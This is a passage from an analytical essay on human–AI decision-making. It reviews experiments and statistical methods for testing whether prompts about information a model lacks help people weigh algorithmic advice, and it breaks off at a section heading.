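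In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) avoid having to collect a first decision from everyone by adapting a method for analyzing medical trials in which some patients don't take the drug. They describe each person by what she would decide without a recommendation and whether she complies when she gets one. The total loss is then what the organization would lose by carrying out the recommendations directly, plus or minus the change that people make by departing from them. A prompt affects this second part. The analysis depends on assuming that a recommendation never pushes anyone away from the recommended action. That is usually reasonable, but it excludes the yes/no version of a negative weight. For example, a screener who planned to close a case because she thought the family's record was spotless might see a recommendation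 to close alongside a middling score, and decide to investigate instead.

### What to compare joint accuracy with

Most studies compare the assisted person with the person alone and the model alone. A fixed average of the two predictions and the best decision possible from all the information are equally useful baselines.

Suppose, in the demand task, that the value of the buyer's private information is typically 30 units and that her misreading of past sales is also typically 30. Both vary independently around zero in the usual bell shape, and demand has a further random part of about 10 that nobody can predict. The typical errors (root mean squared) are then:

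| How the final answer comes about | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 31.6 |
| Buyer alone | 31.6 |
| Half-and-half average | 23.5 |
| Buyer picks one of the two figures, knowing what her private information is worth | 23.8 |
| Buyer uses the best weight in each case | 20.2 |
| Model's prediction plus the full value of private information | 10.0 |

If a group of prompted buyers ends up with a typical error of 27, they have achieved complementarity. But a spreadsheet that averaged their first estimates with the model's predictions would have done better, and it involves no reflection. Complementarity is therefore poor evidence that people know when to rely on the model. Constant weighting can produce it. (To make the comparison fair, the spreadsheet's weight should come from earlier cases, not from the ones under test.)

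The table also shows that accuracy depends heavily on what the person is allowed to do. If she knows exactly what her private information is worth but can only pick one figure or the other, she does no better than if she averaged them. Both results fall far short of the last row, which shows the best accuracy achievable.

A stronger model will not necessarily move a pair closer to that ceiling. Amin and colleagues point out that rising scores on a static benchmark reflect only the value of an AI's output by itself.

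### Separating lost value into its sources

Guo and colleagues measure performance on a scale where 0 is the score from always following the person or always following the AI, whichever is better, and 1 is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both recommendations and picks between them. They then calculate how well the ideal decision-maker would do if required to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did. This separates reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, from discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

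For the screener, always following the score gets 60 of the 100 disagreements right. If the phone call always reveals which side is right, the ideal is 100. She gets 70 right, from 50 correct follows and 20 correct overrides, which puts her at (70 − 60)/40 = 0.25 on the scale. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the score 70 times would follow it in all 60 cases where it is right and in 10 where it is wrong, and so would get 90 right. The screener's reliance loss is therefore (100 − 90)/40 = 0.25 and her discrimination loss is (90 − 70)/40 = 0.5, so two thirds of her total loss comes from choosing the wrong cases to follow.

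An experiment by Bansal and colleagues shows a similar pattern in real data. People answered law school admission questions with an AI whose accuracy was close to theirs. The original paper suggested that explanations had failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. In the reanalysis, people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but nearly all of the loss was discrimination loss, so reducing over-reliance would have helped very little.

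The same method can show that an experiment had little chance of finding complementarity. In a study by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and the AI was so much better than they were that even the ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from their judgments. A reflection prompt tested on such a task would fail to produce complementarity, however good it was.

The benchmark has weaknesses as a measure of the effects of prompts. It covers only choices between two recommendations, so it leaves out the buyer who adds an allowance to the model's figure. Its upper bound can also be too high, because when every case is unique, as with written reviews, an ideal decision-maker fitted to the data can appear to know every answer in advance. Guo and colleagues used this inflated bound for their main results, but report that a more cautious estimate, which groups similar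 cases, supported the same conclusions.

### Unexploited information

A later framework from the same group allows for any use of the information. Its central quantity, in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), by Guo, Wu and colleagues, is the gain from a piece of information *V* over a set of decisions *D*:

gain = *R*(*V* and *D*) − *R*(*D*),

where *R* is the best average score that an ideal decision-maker could get from what is in the brackets. In practice the researcher trains one statistical model to predict outcomes from people's decisions alone and another to predict them from the decisions and *V*, then compares the scores. If *V* improves the predictions a lot, people's decisions did not already reflect it. If it improves them very little, either people had used it or it was worthless to begin with.

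They applied this to an experiment on deepfakes, in which people estimated how likely a video was to be fake, saw an AI's estimate and could then revise their own. Of seven features, such as blurriness and graininess, a flickering face had the largest gain over unaided people's decisions and the smallest over the AI's, so people were missing a clue that the AI's estimates already reflected. Seeing the AI's estimate reduced the gain over people's decisions, but it remained much larger than the gain over the AI's, so people had used only part of the relevant information in the AI's output.

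Some features are useful only in combination. For example, if an outcome depends on whether two coins match, seeing only one coin doesn't help predict it. The researchers therefore average each feature's contribution over all the combinations it could join. This average is called the Shapley value.

In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) extend the method to individual cases and test it on online participants. Participants' decisions improved more when the AI had more information that was missing from their own decisions. They also improved more when the researchers added explanations highlighting this information to the standard ones.

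For a reflection prompt, *V* would be the private facts and *D* the final judgments, and a successful prompt should make the gain smaller. The researcher needs a record of the private facts, which is easy to get in a laboratory but hard at a hotline. The measure also misses consistent mistakes, because the ideal decision-maker corrects them. Suppose a buyer always adds 0.3 per unit of her private number to the model's figure, where 0.75 would be right. Anyone who knows this habit and the model's figure can work out the private number exactly from her answer. Adding the private number to the model's figure and her answer therefore produces no measured gain, even though her answers are still poor. For this reason, researchers need to report accuracy alongside unexploited information.

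### Testing whether people know anything the model lacks

Before testing a prompt, researchers should check whether people have any useful information that the model lacks. Comparing their accuracy with the model's is not enough to show this. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an outcome that is the sum of a recorded feature, an unrecorded feature and noise. The expert sees both features but registers only whether each is above or below zero. She can easily predict less accurately than a model that uses the recorded feature's exact value, but she still has information that no model could extract from the records.

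One test of whether an expert knows anything beyond the records uses pairs of cases with nearly identical records. Within each pair, a coin toss decides whether to swap the expert's two judgments. If she knows nothing beyond the records, the shuffled judgments should fit the outcomes about as well as the real ones. The researcher repeats the shuffle many times and counts how often the shuffled judgments fit at least as well. If the expert gave the higher rating to the right case in all of ten pairs, only one shuffle in 1,024 would be expected to match her. The test gave strong evidence that physicians deciding whether to admit or discharge emergency room patients with gastrointestinal bleeding used information outside a standard risk score, although the score was arguably more accurate than their decisions.

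Close pairs are rare when records are detailed. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) instead use larger groups of cases that a whole class of models cannot tell apart. Within each group, every model's predictions have at most a slight relationship with the outcome. If an expert's judgments do vary with the outcome there, they add information that the models miss. They prove that, for outcomes between 0 and 1, a simple regression on the expert's judgment within a group has a lower mean squared error than any model in the class, by at least four times the squared covariance between judgment and outcome, minus a small allowance for imperfect groups.

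Suppose half the cases in a group are positive and half are negative, and the expert classifies 70 percent of each kind correctly. The covariance is then 0.10, and the error falls from 0.25 to 0.21.

They tried the method on 500 chest X-rays, with eight algorithms looking for a collapsed lung. Overall, three radiologists were statistically indistinguishable from the algorithms. But in 148 of the X-rays (29.6 percent), all eight algorithms predicted a collapsed lung. Within this group, the radiologists correctly cleared 43, 48 and 19 percent of the patients without the condition and identified 84, 73 and 93 percent of those with it. The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they had no private information in the sense used here, but they read the shared images in a way the algorithms could not. The test does not separate expertise that comes from private information from expertise in reading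 shared information, and a prompt about missing inputs is relevant only to the first.

The test also works best when decisions don't affect outcomes. A diagnosis does not change whether a lung has collapsed, but a decision to investigate a family may well change whether a child is later removed. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisors, checking whether their actions predict students' later results beyond what administrative data can explain. A positive result is necessary but not sufficient to show that advisors choose the right students to help, because effective advice given to students at random would also produce one.

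### The record on combinations of people and AI

Reviews of experiments on assisted decisions suggest that it may be hard to improve joint accuracy with a prompt. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2021 review of 53 papers that measured the performance of people alone, algorithms alone and the two together. The assisted person did best in 16 of them.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, using Hedges' *g*, a difference measured in standard deviations. People assisted by AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 percent interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did better than either alone where people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone where the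 AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues cite a study that used the same design for two tasks and found that people and AI together were less accurate than the AI alone on one, but more accurate than either alone on the other. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent and the two together 69 percent. In classifying bird photographs, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 81 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust their own judgment.

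These results are mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old. If the pattern persists, adding a person will lower accuracy on more tasks as models get stronger. The meta-analysis does not directly address reflection prompts. It found no significant difference between systems with and without explanations or confidence displays, but it did not compare results by whether people had facts that the AI lacked. Effects also varied enormously between studies, so the average is a weak guide to the effect in any particular study.

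### How many people a study needs

Estimating an interaction precisely requires many participants. In one experiment described later, which had 343 participants, the estimate of the interaction had a standard error of 0.035. At the usual 5 percent significance level, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times the standard error of its estimate (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for power). For this experiment, that is an interaction of about 0.10 (2.8 × 0.035) on the scale of weight on advice.

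Standard errors are inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so detecting an interaction of 0.05 requires a standard error of about 0.018 and 343 × (0.098/0.05)², or about 1,320, participants. A null result from 343 people is therefore compatible with a real effect of 0.05.

Whether an effect that small matters depends on how many forecasts are made. Suppose a buyer gives the advice a constant weight of 0.5 and has a typical misreading of 30 units. Her private information is worth 75 units in half the cases and 3 in the other half, and it points up as often as down. A prompt that moves her weight to 0.475 in the first kind of case and 0.525 in the second produces an interaction of 0.05 in size and reduces her typical error from 30.5 to 29.3 units, about 4 percent. For a retailer with millions of forecasts, that could justify adding a line of text to a screen, but nobody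 in a small office would notice the difference.

Giving each participant more cases improves precision less than recruiting more participants, because people differ in how they respond to a prompt. If half of the variance in the estimate comes from these differences, doubling the number of cases per person reduces the number of participants needed by only a quarter.

### Trial arms that separate information, reminder and reflection

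A prompt that works might do so because it tells people something new, because it keeps that information in view, or because it makes them think. A trial can separate these by adding one element at a time:

| Arm | What people see besides the prediction |
|---|---|
| Control | Nothing |
| Information | A list of the model's inputs, once, at the start |
| Reminder | The same list at every case |
| Reminder and wait | The list at every case, with a delay before they can answer |
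| Reflection | The list at every case, and the question "Would anything you know surprise someone who had seen only these inputs?" |
| Adjustment | The list at every case, and the question "How far should the model's figure move to account for what it does not use?" |

Comparing the first two arms measures the effect of information, and comparing the second and third measures the effect of repeating it. The reflection arm should be compared with the arm with the wait, because answering a question also slows people down. The last arm uses the request proposed in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*.

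Detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 660 people per arm, or nearly 4,000 for all six, assuming the 343 participants were split evenly between two groups. Correcting for three planned comparisons increases the required sample by a third. A team with less money would do better to drop arms than to run all six with 100 people in each.

The choice of cases matters as much as the choice of arms. Some cases should contain private facts with almost no predictive value, because otherwise selective reliance cannot be distinguished from a general loss of trust. Others should contain private facts that can largely be predicted from the records, to detect double counting. A short quiz at the end on which inputs the model used would help interpret a null result. If people in the information arm answer it correctly but still give the model the same weight in every case, the obstacle is probably habit.

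## Experiments that vary who holds which information

Some experiments vary what information people have rather than whether they see a reflection prompt. They give or withhold a photograph, a patient's history or a partner's evidence, and show how people combine two bodies of information with little or no prompting. The results give some idea of how much a prompt could add.

### Photographs that the model lacked

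Hemmer, Vössing and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams*, asked people online to estimate the listing prices of 15 houses in Southern California. Their model, a random forest (which averages the predictions of many decision trees), used each house's street, city, floor area and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. One group saw the same five facts. The other group also saw a photograph of the house, which the model did not have.

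For each house, participants entered their own estimate, saw the model's prediction with a range of uncertainty around it, and then adjusted that prediction as well as they could. The researchers recruited 120 people and kept 101, of whom 53 had no photographs and 48 had them. The average absolute errors were:

| | Without photographs | With photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
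| Model alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Person with the model | $160,095 | $148,009 |

Without photographs, people with the model did about as well as the model alone, and the $2,985 difference could easily be chance. With photographs, they beat the model by $15,071, a statistically significant difference. Private information seems to have produced this complementarity.

The photograph reduced people's average error by $50,772 when they worked without the model, but by only $12,086, about a quarter as much, when they had it. Some of this difference must be due to overlap, because a photograph shows that a house is big and stands on an expensive street, and the model already has the floor area and the street. People may also have made poor use of whatever was new in the photograph. The average errors do not show how much of the difference each explanation accounts for.

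*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the same experiment, calculates how much participants could have reduced the model's error by always choosing the better of two estimates, their own or the model's. With photographs, the possible reduction was $61,970, and participants achieved 45 percent of it. Without photographs, it was $42,995, and they achieved 34 percent. Their other departures from the model's estimates, including those on houses where the model was closer, added a net $12,789 to the error with photographs and $11,483 without.

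Hemmer and colleagues conclude that private information both increased the potential gain and helped people realize more of it. The second conclusion is less secure. The people without photographs knew almost nothing that the model didn't, yet perfect choices would still have gained them $42,995. Much of this "potential" is luck, because a rough guess sometimes lands nearer the price than a good prediction, and nobody can tell in advance when it will. The rise from 34 to 45 percent could also have occurred because people with photographs gave the model less weight on every house. To show selective reliance, the researchers would have had to compare the weight people gave the model on houses where the photograph was informative with the weight they gave it on houses where it wasn't.

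On three of the 15 houses, the final answers were on average more accurate than both the people's own estimates and the model's. Hemmer and colleagues take this as proof that collaboration can produce something neither side had. But simply averaging the two estimates can also give a more accurate answer than either one when one is too high and the other too low.

There are two other reasons for caution. The researchers removed participants whose answers were outliers, 12 of the 60 in the photograph group and 7 in the other group. The setting was also favorable. The introduction told everyone that the model had not seen the photographs, and the task was to adjust the model's figure, which is close to the request in the adjustment arm of the trial outlined earlier. Both groups got the same instructions, so the experiment cannot show what difference they made. People without them might have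 done worse.

Hemmer and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people and the model saw the same thing but had different skills. With the help of one of two models, 144 people sorted 15 distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as dog or airplane. Each model got 4 of the 15 wrong, but the researchers had trained one, the complementary model, to do well on pictures that people find hard. People got about 30 percent wrong alone, 25 percent with the ordinary model and 15 percent with the complementary one. They achieved 58 percent of the gain from perfect choices with the ordinary model and 89 percent with the complementary one.

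So people can be quite selective without a prompt, presumably in part because anyone who can plainly see a dog knows that "airplane" is wrong. A photograph of a house doesn't allow the same check, since a well-kept garden doesn't show that a price is $80,000 too low. A prompt probably helps more in tasks like house appraisal, where private information bears on the answer but doesn't by itself reveal that the model has made a mistake. The researchers also picked the 15 pictures so that the two models would make different mistakes, so the 89 percent describes an unusually good match between people and model.

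### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with professional radiologists. The AI made predictions from the medical image, and only the radiologist could have the patient's clinical history. Radiologists read images alone, with the AI's prediction, with the history, or with both.

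In one part of the experiment, 107 radiologists each read 60 cases, 30 with the AI and 30 without, and had the history for half of each set. In another, 33 radiologists read 60 cases under all four conditions. The preregistered plan, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence*, explains that comparing radiologists with themselves removes the differences between individuals, which makes effects easier to detect. But a radiologist may remember an image from an earlier round, so a group that saw each case only once is also useful.

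The clinical history improved the radiologists' performance on average, but the AI's predictions did not. The radiologists therefore had valuable private information and were able to use it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement from the AI's predictions to two errors. Radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, and they treated them as statistically independent of their own information. The August 2026 version of the paper reports the same results.

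These errors can seem to have opposite effects, since treating overlapping evidence as independent usually means giving it too much weight. To show how they interact, consider an invented case in which a disease has a 50 percent probability before anyone looks at the image. The radiologist's reading justifies a probability of 88 percent, and the AI's prediction is equally informative. Because both rely on the same image, their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The table shows what she should conclude if the AI also gives 88 percent and if it gives 12 percent instead, assuming that the evidence behind each reading is normally distributed.

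| | AI says 88% | AI says 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct conclusion | 94% | 50% |
| Treats the AI as independent | 98% | 50% |
| Treats the AI as independent and gives it half weight | 95% | 73% |

The two errors nearly cancel when the AI agrees with her, but not when it disagrees. If two equally good readings point in opposite directions, she should be undecided, but she still thinks the disease is likely. Advice can help most when the two readings disagree, so this pattern could explain why the AI's predictions helped so little.

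The example also shows why a good prompt for her would be hard to write. "Give the AI more weight" corrects her when the AI disagrees but makes her overconfident when it agrees. "The AI has not seen the patient's history" is true, but it may strengthen her impression that the AI is an independent second opinion. Correcting that impression would require telling her what information she and the AI share, such as the image. The experiment tested none of these messages.

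Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless such mistakes can be corrected, each case should usually go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. Amin and colleagues reach a compatible theoretical result for people who double count. In their model, complementarity is possible only if an improving AI becomes good enough to help a person before it becomes good enough to replace her, and the range of AI ability between those two points narrows as the overlap in their information grows. That overlap may well be high when a radiologist and an AI read the same image, and the patient's history reduces it.

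### Letting the AI decide the confident cases

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) derived a rule for assigning each case to either a person or the AI in online fact-checking. Participants judged whether statements were true or false. The AI gave a calibrated probability that each statement was true, meaning that about 80 percent of the statements it rated at 80 percent were true.

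The researchers first measured *V*(*x*), the share of correct answers people gave after seeing the AI's probability *x*. They compared this with the accuracy of following the AI, which is the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*. For example, if the AI gives a probability of 95 percent and people who see it are right 88 percent of the time, they would do better to follow the AI, and the organization would do better not to ask them. The experiment showed this pattern wherever the AI was confident, so the best policy was to let the AI decide those cases alone and to send the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's probability.

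A second round of the experiment tested five policies, and their accuracy came within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions. The best policy did no detectably better than one that divided the cases the same way but hid the AI's probability from the people who handled the uncertain ones, so nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases. Seeing the AI's probability did help when people had to decide every case themselves. A rough signal with three levels, such as "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true", worked about as well as the exact number.

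Agarwal and colleagues also estimate that at least 7.7 percent of people's wrong answers came from errors in combining their own view with the AI's. For someone who gets 25 answers in 100 wrong with the AI's help, combining the two perfectly would correct about two of them. That is a minimum, so an ideal prompt might correct more. But the policy of automating confident cases performed about as well as perfect combination, without requiring anyone to change how they think.

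In a task like this one, an organization that is free to automate has little reason to use prompts. But at the Allegheny hotline, a person has to make or confirm the decision, and screeners hear things that would sometimes overturn a confident score. A rule that divides cases by the AI's confidence would automate some of the cases where this happens. The fact-checking result is weaker evidence for settings where private facts are rare but important.

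People made too little use of the AI in both experiments, but for different reasons. In the radiology study, they gave the AI's predictions too little weight, while in the fact-checking study they gave the AI about the right weight but were overconfident in their own view. Either error can leave a person's final judgment too close to her initial one, but the two errors need different corrections.

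Suppose a fact-checker's own evidence justifies a probability of 60 percent that a statement is true, but she treats it as worth 75 percent. If the AI's independent evidence points to 30 percent, she should conclude 39 percent and call the statement false, but she concludes 56 percent and calls it true. Telling her to trust the AI more would correct that answer. But if the AI's evidence points to 70 percent, she should conclude 78 percent and already reaches 88 percent, so giving the AI more weight would move her further from the correct probability. She needs to put less faith in her own view, and a prompt to reflect on what she knows and the AI doesn't could easily make her put more faith in it.

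### Two views of a jar

Another way to avoid people's errors in combining evidence is to use a formula. Liu and Steyvers (2024), in *Combining Human and AI Strengths in Object Counting under Information Asymmetry*, gave people and an AI different views of a jar and had each estimate the number of objects in it. Their statistical model combined the two estimates according to the quality of the information behind each. The combined estimate was more accurate than people alone, the AI alone, or methods that ignored the difference in information.

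A simple calculation shows where such an advantage can come from. Suppose estimates typically miss by 10 objects with a clear view of a jar and by 30 with an obstructed view, and the errors are independent. The person has the clear view of half the jars, and the AI has the clear view of the others. The best constant weight is then one half, which gives a typical miss of about 16. A formula that instead gives a weight of 0.9 to whichever estimate comes from the clear view has a typical miss of about 9.5, so it achieves selective reliance without any judgment by the person.

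The formula requires a measure of how good each side's information is in each case. This is easy to get with jars, because the researcher decides who sees what. At a hotline, nobody records whether a caller supplied something decisive or only repeated gossip. Before seeing the score, the screener could rate how much she learned from each call beyond what was in the records. Asking for this rating is itself a reflection prompt, and the rating could go into a formula even if she is bad at deciding what to do with it. Researchers would need past cases with known outcomes to estimate how much weight the formula should give her ratings.

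People may also change their answers once they know that a formula will use them. Agarwal and colleagues left such systems out of their designs partly because a person might exaggerate her view to pull the result towards it. They also found that collecting people's assessments added almost nothing once the AI was deciding the cases it was confident about.

### When a partner gathers half of the evidence

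People might underuse an AI's prediction because they distrust algorithms or because they don't understand where the prediction came from. *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2026) removed both possibilities by replacing the AI with another person who did exactly the same task as the participant.

An urn held 20 balls, between 4 and 16 of them red, and participants had to guess how many were red. They could draw on two sets of evidence, each consisting of 1, 5 or 9 balls drawn at random and put back. In one condition a participant drew both sets herself. In the others, a partner drew one of them. The researchers then fitted the equation

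guess = *α* + *β*ₒ × own draws + *β*ₚ × partner's draws,

where each set of draws counts as the number of red balls minus the number of white ones. Someone who treats the two sets alike has *β*ₒ = *β*ₚ. Participants consistently gave their partner's draws less weight:

| Participants | How they learned the partner's draws | Weight compared with own draws |
|---|---|---|
| 500 people in Chennai, India | Conversation with the partner | 54% less |
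| | The experimenter told them | 87% less |
| | The experimenter told them, then conversation | 46% less |
| 292 people in Chennai | Sat beside the partner and watched | 41% less |
| 4,489 people online in the UK and US | Saw the draws on a screen | 17% less |

Suppose a participant raises her guess by 1.5 balls after drawing four red balls and one white one. A 41 percent reduction means that she would raise it by only about 0.9 after watching her partner draw the same five balls.

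The mistake cost participants money. In the Chennai experiments, a perfect guess paid 105 rupees, close to a third of a typical day's earnings. Partners shared the payment equally, so neither had a reason to mislead the other. Even so, in the version where partners talked, an extra draw by a partner raised a participant's earnings 82 percent less than an extra draw of her own.

Poor communication cannot be the main reason, because the gap remained when the experimenter reported the draws and when participants watched them happen. In the online experiment, neither doubling the stakes, nor using identical animations for both people's draws, nor stopping the partner from guessing reduced the gap. Forgetting doesn't seem to explain all of it either. Among participants who recalled both sets of draws perfectly, the gap was 9 percent, although this estimate falls just short of the usual standard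 for statistical significance.

These results are discouraging for a remedy that only informs people. The participants already knew who had drawn which balls and that both people were drawing from the same urn, so a message listing what each side knew would have given them no new information. Asking them to check their weighting might not have worked either. In a survey at the end of the online experiment, 77 percent said that they had treated both sets of draws the same, but they gave their partner's draws 15 percent less weight.

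Information could still help people in a different position, such as Allegheny's screeners, who did not know which data points the score used and so could not allow for overlap with their own information. But even with a list of those data points, they may keep giving too little weight to evidence they didn't gather themselves. A prompt about private information could even strengthen this tendency by directing attention to the evidence people already favor.

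It is hard to say how large the effect would be with a model. A model's prediction summarizes many records rather than a handful of balls, and some people prefer an algorithm's advice to the same advice from a person. The range from 17 to 87 percent also shows how much depends on the setting.

In the online experiment, participants who had to click a button to make their own draws gave their partner's draws 17 to 19 percent less weight than their own. When participants' own draws appeared without a click, the gap shrank to 4 percent and was not distinguishable from zero. Conlon and colleagues suggest that people might learn more from others if they had to work to uncover the information. An interface could apply this by having a screener open the main records behind a score before the score appears.

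However, the experiment did not test that. It removed the effort from people's own draws but did not add any to their partner's, so the gap may have closed because their own evidence became less appealing. A screener cannot remove the effort from her phone call, so a trial would need to test whether adding effort on the model's side works as well. It would have to compare people who uncover the model's inputs themselves with people who see the same inputs already on the screen.

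## The house price experiment on prompts about missing information

Holstein and colleagues ran the most direct test of a reflection prompt, comparing people who saw one with people who did not. They recruited 664 adults in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid online studies, and through Facebook groups and Nextdoor. Each participant estimated the sale prices of 24 houses in Ames, Iowa, with a model's prediction on the screen. The first 12 houses were for training, and after each answer participants saw the actual price next to their own estimate and the model's. The last 12 were the test, with no feedback. Everyone saw the same houses in a random order.

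The screen listed eight facts about each house: the year it was built, its zoning, its heating, the numbers of full and half bathrooms, whether it had a paved drive, and ratings of its overall condition and of its material and finish. Participants saw no photographs and did not learn the town or the date of sale. The model, a linear regression, used five of these facts. The researchers withheld the material rating, the number of full bathrooms and the type of heating. The model was 69.77 percent accurate, while a version with all eight facts, which was never shown to participants, was 80.63 percent accurate. The researchers picked the houses so that adding the missing facts would raise the model's prediction for half of them and lower it for the other half. Otherwise, participants could have done well by always estimating above the model's prediction.

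One group saw no prompt. A second group saw a notice at the start of training that named the three facts the model lacked. A third group saw the same notice and then a reminder at every house, in both training and the test. The reminder highlighted the three facts and began, "The model does not have access to the information highlighted in yellow." It then listed the facts and suggested that the participant might want to consider this.

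These groups match the control, information and reminder arms of the trial outlined earlier, except that the notice listed information the model lacked instead of its inputs. Participants could read the prompt to reflect and carry on as before, because nobody had to answer a question or wait before entering a price.

### Three kinds of missing fact

Holstein and colleagues withheld these three facts because each one predicts the price well by itself, but they add different amounts to the model's accuracy. The material rating raises accuracy by 6.23 percentage points, and the number of bathrooms raises it by another 4.64. The type of heating adds only 0.80 points, because the model's other inputs already provide most of the same information. The first two gains add up to the whole difference in accuracy between the two versions of the model, so heating apparently adds nothing once the model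 has the other two facts.

Heating is therefore the fact that could reveal double counting, though not very well, because 10 of the 12 training houses had the same type of heating. Participants could learn little about heating from the feedback, so anyone who used it in the test would mostly have relied on what they already knew about houses.

### Effects on weighting

The researchers did not collect initial estimates, so they could not calculate weight on advice. Instead, they regressed people's test answers on the model's prediction and the three missing facts, with every variable measured in standard deviations. In the group without a prompt, the coefficients were 0.381 on the model's prediction, 0.245 on bathrooms and 0.223 on the material rating. The coefficient on heating was −0.067, which was not distinguishable from zero. So even people who had not been told what the model was missing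 used the two missing facts that mattered, and they largely ignored heating, which did not matter.

The mean square of the residual, the unexplained part of people's answers, was almost half as large with repeated reminders as in the other groups. The whole drop came from the 172 people who said they had spent "a lot" or "a great deal" of time browsing homes online; the other 492 had less experience. Holstein and colleagues conclude that the reminders led experienced people to rely more on a combination of the model's prediction and the missing facts, and less on their own judgment of everything else.

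Some of the comments participants wrote afterwards fit this. One experienced participant who saw the reminders assumed that the model had used average values for whatever it didn't know, and adjusted its prediction up or down. This is close to the strategy that worked best in the earlier demand example. An experienced participant who saw only the first notice said that the predictions hadn't helped at all, especially since they were missing information.

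But a few erratic people could also produce a change like this. If experienced people make up a quarter of the sample and account for the whole drop, their mean squared residual without reminders must have been four or five times that of the less experienced. With three groups, there were only about 57 experienced people in each. Suppose 54 of them typically differ from the regression's prediction by $20,000 and the other three by $150,000. Those three nearly quadruple the group's mean squared residual. A few people who kept pricing Ames houses as if they were in an expensive city might be enough, and they could easily have landed in the same group by chance. Recomputing the result without the most extreme participants would show whether this happened.

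Less experienced participants changed differently. With repeated reminders, their coefficient on the material rating was 0.093 higher than without a prompt, a statistically significant difference. This is the clearest sign in the study that a reminder makes people use a particular missing fact more. However, the researchers estimated eight such interactions for this group, and only this one was significant. If the prompts had no effect and the eight tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about one in three.

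It is also unclear whether using the rating more was an improvement. The paper compares the groups' coefficients with each other, but not with the coefficients that would have predicted prices best. If people were already giving the rating enough weight, a higher coefficient would mean they overused it.

Neither prompt clearly changed how closely people's answers followed the model's prediction. The interaction coefficients were −0.058 for the single notice and −0.047 for the reminders, each with a standard error of just under 0.05. Even a clear change would have been hard to interpret, because the model calculates its prediction from five facts that participants could also see, and the regression does not include those facts separately. Someone who never looked at the prediction but gave newer houses higher prices would still seem to follow it.

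### Effects on accuracy

People with the model were more accurate than the model alone in every group. On average, their estimates were $17,841 closer to the sale price. The table shows this lead for each group, and how each prompt changed people's error compared with no prompt. A negative number means error fell, and standard errors are in brackets.

| | No prompt | One notice | Notice and reminders |
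|---|---|---|---|
| Lead over the model | $17,466 | $15,560 | $20,226 |
| Change in error, everyone | | 0.017 (0.020) | −0.030 (0.019) |
| Change in error, less experienced | | 0.035 (0.018) | −0.009 (0.018) |
| Change in error, more experienced | | −0.028 (0.058) | −0.087 (0.054) |

Neither prompt significantly reduced error. The only effect the paper marks as significant is that the single notice increased error among less experienced participants.

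People's lead over the model is also weak evidence of how well they and the model worked together. No group estimated prices without the model, so it is unknown whether its predictions helped. People who could see all eight facts and had practiced on 12 houses might have beaten a model with five facts without looking at its output.

### Why a single notice might do harm

Holstein and colleagues suggest that the single notice lowered people's trust in the model as a whole. They argue that reminders of exactly which facts were missing limited people's doubts to those facts, so people could still benefit from the rest of the prediction.

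However, the two prompts were equally specific, because the single notice also named the three facts. The explanation works only if, by the time of the test, people had forgotten which facts the model was missing and just remembered that it was missing something. That is plausible after a dozen houses, but the study did not test what they remembered.

If lost trust were the cause, less experienced people who saw the single notice should also have followed the model less closely. But their coefficient on the model's prediction was only 0.024 lower than without a prompt, with a standard error of 0.045. The coefficient fell more among experienced people, by 0.170, but their error did not rise. Neither drop was statistically significant. The participant who dismissed the model because it lacked information was also experienced.

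What did change among the less experienced was the general level of their estimates. For an average house, people who saw the single notice gave prices 0.093 standard deviations higher than people without a prompt. (The paper prints the standard error of this estimate as 0.216, which cannot be right for a result it marks as significant at the 0.1 percent level. A misplaced decimal point would explain it. Another standard error in the same table is negative, so the smaller details need some caution.)

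A general rise in prices suggests a different mistake. People who are told that the model has no data on the bathrooms or the quality of the materials may feel they should add to its prediction to account for them. But a model trained without those facts already includes their average effect, and for half of these houses the right adjustment was downwards. People who make this mistake trust the model's prediction enough to start from it, so telling them that it already reflects typical values for the missing information would be a better remedy than defending the model. The experiment did not test such a message, and this account doesn't explain why people who saw the reminders showed no similar rise.

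Chance may be the simplest explanation. The printed regressions allow for differences between houses but not between participants, so they treat one person's 12 answers as if 12 people had given them. If some people misjudge prices more than others throughout, the true standard errors are larger than the printed ones. With 12 answers each, they grow by a factor of

√(1 + 11*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the share of the variation in error that comes from lasting differences between people. If *ρ* is only 0.1, the factor is 1.45. The standard error of the 0.035 increase then rises from 0.018 to 0.026, and the result is no longer close to significant. It was borderline to begin with, since 0.035 is 1.94 times 0.018 and the usual threshold is 1.96. A few people who guess high on every house, if they happened to land in the single-notice group, would raise both its prices and its error.

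### Heating and double counting

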